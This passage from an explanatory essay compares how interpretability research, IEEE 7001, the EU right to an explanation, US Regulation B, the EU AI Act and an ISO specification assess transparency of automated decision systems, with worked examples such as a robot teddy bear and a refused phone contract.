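A later project tests individual weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes two complementary checks for whether a single weight is interpretable, and applies them to sparse models and, for comparison, dense ones. An automated pipeline based on a language model carries out the analysis, according to *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which describes the same approach. The aim is to explain a weight across all the training data, because one weight can have different functions in different tasks. This comes closer to Lipton's decomposability than counting connections does.

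The project reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models pass, far more than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which can make the total misleading. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, a tester can call 99.9% of the model interpretable before explaining anything, so only the share of non-zero weights with a good explanation is informative.

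A model can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. *The Standard Interpretable Model* marks weight-sparse transformers as failing all three premises, because sparsity limits how a network computes but doesn't tie its parts to a user's concepts. By that standard, the nine connections that close a quotation don't count toward any premise, while a linear map with 1.2 million coefficients satisfies the third.

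## Standards and laws: transparency that an assessor can check

Regulators and courts have to decide whether a particular company has met its obligations, so they need a cut-off, whereas researchers who measure interpretability can report a number and leave the cut-off to others. Most of the tests that regulators and courts use concern what the company must disclose or record, and only indirectly what kind of model it runs.

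### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, is the most systematic attempt at a transparency scale. It covers any system that makes decisions in response to data, including robots, chatbots and loan software. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and the reasoning behind it. The final version is *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022).

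The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the recipient. This differs from Lipton's sense of a transparent model, because an explanation from a separate method could also count.

The standard names five groups of people who need such information: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. A level is a requirement, and the assessor determines only whether the system demonstrably meets it, so each scale is a series of binary tests. Winfield and colleagues give these shortened definitions for robots:

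| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
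| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, but those for users are not, so a manufacturer may provide the simulation instead of the manual. The working group wrote level 1 to match what well-designed robots already had and made the higher levels more demanding. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made it easy to generate fluent answers to the questions at those levels, so the presence of an answer is now weaker evidence of transparency.

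### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues assess RoboTED, a fictional toy with motorised limbs, cameras that recognise faces, and a chatbot that runs in the cloud.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it starts up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate and descriptions of the system and its validation |
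| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can obtain |

None of this evidence is about what kind of model decides what the bear says. If the manufacturer replaced the chatbot with 20 fixed replies that anyone could read, the five levels would stay the same.

The assessment is better at finding missing features. RoboTED's original design had no data log, which would have made accidents all but impossible to investigate, according to an earlier ethical risk assessment. RoboTED gets level 2 for investigators on the assumption that the manufacturer has added one. A strict assessor might still object, because the levels are cumulative, so level 2 also requires the level 1 recording device, and the evidence covers only the log. A device that records a child's bedroom would also conflict with privacy, as Winfield and colleagues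 acknowledge.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Almost every robot comes with a manual, which could be enough to comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to say only that a system complies, and want assessors to report its level for each group.

Which levels are enough depends on an assessment of the harm the system could do, and the standard doesn't fix them. In a second example, a company that plans a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators. Its reason for stopping there is that the robot will have few behaviours and won't learn.

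An assessor can easily check that a robot answers "why" questions, but it is harder to check that the answers are accurate. Suppose the vacuum cleaner stops and reports an obstacle, but its log shows a low battery. To find such errors, the assessor would have to compare many answers with the log and decide how many mismatches to tolerate. The log must also record the reasons correctly. The working group discussed whether systems should interpret their own behaviour at all, since doing so could introduce errors.

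The challenges that Winfield and colleagues list include whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but not understand the behaviour that emerges from them, as may happen with a deep neural network. They leave this question unanswered. Both their worked examples are fictional, and they report no trial in which independent assessors rated the same system, so it is unknown how often assessors would agree.

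### A refusal over a €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) determines what that information must include.

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

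Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic. The company claimed a trade secret and went to court, where it lost in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, then decided the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court.

That court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

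- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

With this list, CK could have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted her to see scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's explanation.

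The Court of Justice instead read the right as requiring the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can contest the decision. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

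A simulatable model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. The Court's doubts about formulas are reasonable, because JPMorgan staff misjudged the size of effects when they saw the coefficients of a two-input model. The alternative the Court suggests resembles the smallest-change query, which software can attempt for any model, including a neural network.

Such an explanation can be true and still not show which data affected the decision. Suppose an applicant has lived at her address for one year and has made two late payments. One lender accepts anyone with at least three years at the same address. Another subtracts the number of late payments from the number of years and accepts anyone with a result of at least 1. Both refuse her, and both can truthfully tell her that three years at her address would have been enough and two would not. But if she had made no late payments, the second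 lender would have accepted her and the first would not. She can't tell from the explanation whether the late payments counted, so a court would also have to enforce the Court's other requirement, that she learn which data the lender used.

The ruling also means that in some cases only an official will be able to verify the explanation. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

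### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give the specific, principal reasons when they refuse credit. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" and "age of automobile" are both acceptable reasons, even though an applicant who reads the second may not know whether a newer car would help. The rule sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to be helpful.

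The interpretation describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Take an invented lender with a pass mark of 85 and an applicant with 60 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
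|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Debt ratio | 20 | 32 | 12 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 10 |

If the lender reports two reasons, the first method yields debt ratio and length of residence, while the second yields late payments and debt ratio. An assessor who knows which method the lender used can check the notice exactly, but two compliant lenders with identical models could give the same person different reasons.

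Both methods require a separate score for each factor, which an additive model supplies. For a model with interactions, someone must first decide how to divide the joint effects among the factors. For a neural network, the lender needs a post-hoc method. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) warned that such methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence.

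The CFPB withdrew this guidance in May 2025, together with a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and also withdraws dozens of other documents. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give specific reasons. But the CFPB also said it was reducing enforcement and would give low priority to lenders whose conduct departed from the withdrawn documents. Other federal agencies and the states share some of the CFPB's powers.

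A revised Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes. They concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. None of them concerns the reasons lenders give for refusing credit.

A Colorado law enacted in May 2026 adds to the federal duties. Companies that use automated systems in important decisions must send people additional disclosures within 30 days of an adverse outcome. A lender's federal notice can serve as this disclosure if it also meets the state's requirements, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

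### The EU AI Act and an ISO specification

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the system itself. Providers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover, for example, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. So for a credit model, the audience is the bank that uses it rather than the applicant.

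The Act does not specify how much transparency is enough. European standards bodies are meant to supply the detail in harmonised standards. Once the EU has officially cited such a standard, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission proposed delaying the rules partly because these standards were late. Under the amendments that entered into force in July 2026, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

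ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification on explainability, describes methods for meeting the needs of various groups. A developer can use it to choose an explanation, but not to determine whether a system passes.

### Meeting the requirements without understanding the model

The tests differ in who applies them and in what that person looks at:

| Test | Who decides | Evidence | Result |
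|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | The assessor, who may work for the manufacturer | Documents, logs and functions | Met or not met at each level |
| EU right to an explanation | A data protection authority or court | The explanation, plus any secret material the company submits | Sufficient or not, case by case |
| Regulation B | Regulators and courts | The stated reasons and the factors the lender scored | Compliant or not |
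| Article 13 | For credit scoring, first the provider, then possibly an authority | The system's design, documentation and instructions | Compliant or not |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Nobody | None required | No verdict |

A company could satisfy much of this with a model that nobody understands, by writing a manual, installing a log, and telling a refused customer what change in her data would have led to approval. Regulation B is harder to satisfy this way because the reasons have to be accurate, but the notice still doesn't have to describe how the model works. The coverage criterion that Merry and colleagues offer to regulators would be stricter because it requires an explanation of every part.

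Others can enforce a duty to disclose specific information. In CK's case, an official could see that the favourable information she received conflicted with the assessment that led to her refusal, without understanding the model. A simpler model would not have helped her while the company kept it secret. An accident investigator with a log can find out whether a robot's sensors detected a person on the stairs, even if the network that processed the signal remains opaque.

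This reply depends on someone enforcing the duty. CK was still waiting for an explanation when the Court of Justice ruled, more than five years after the first Austrian court decided in her favour. The CFPB's lower enforcement priorities raise the same problem for American borrowers.

An assessor could also make some requirements stricter by testing whether people can use the information. For level 1 of the users' scale in IEEE 7001, ten people could read the manual and predict what the robot would do in ten situations. The manufacturer would pass if at least eight of them got nine or more predictions right. Those thresholds would need to be justified, but a manual that nobody could follow would no longer meet the requirement.
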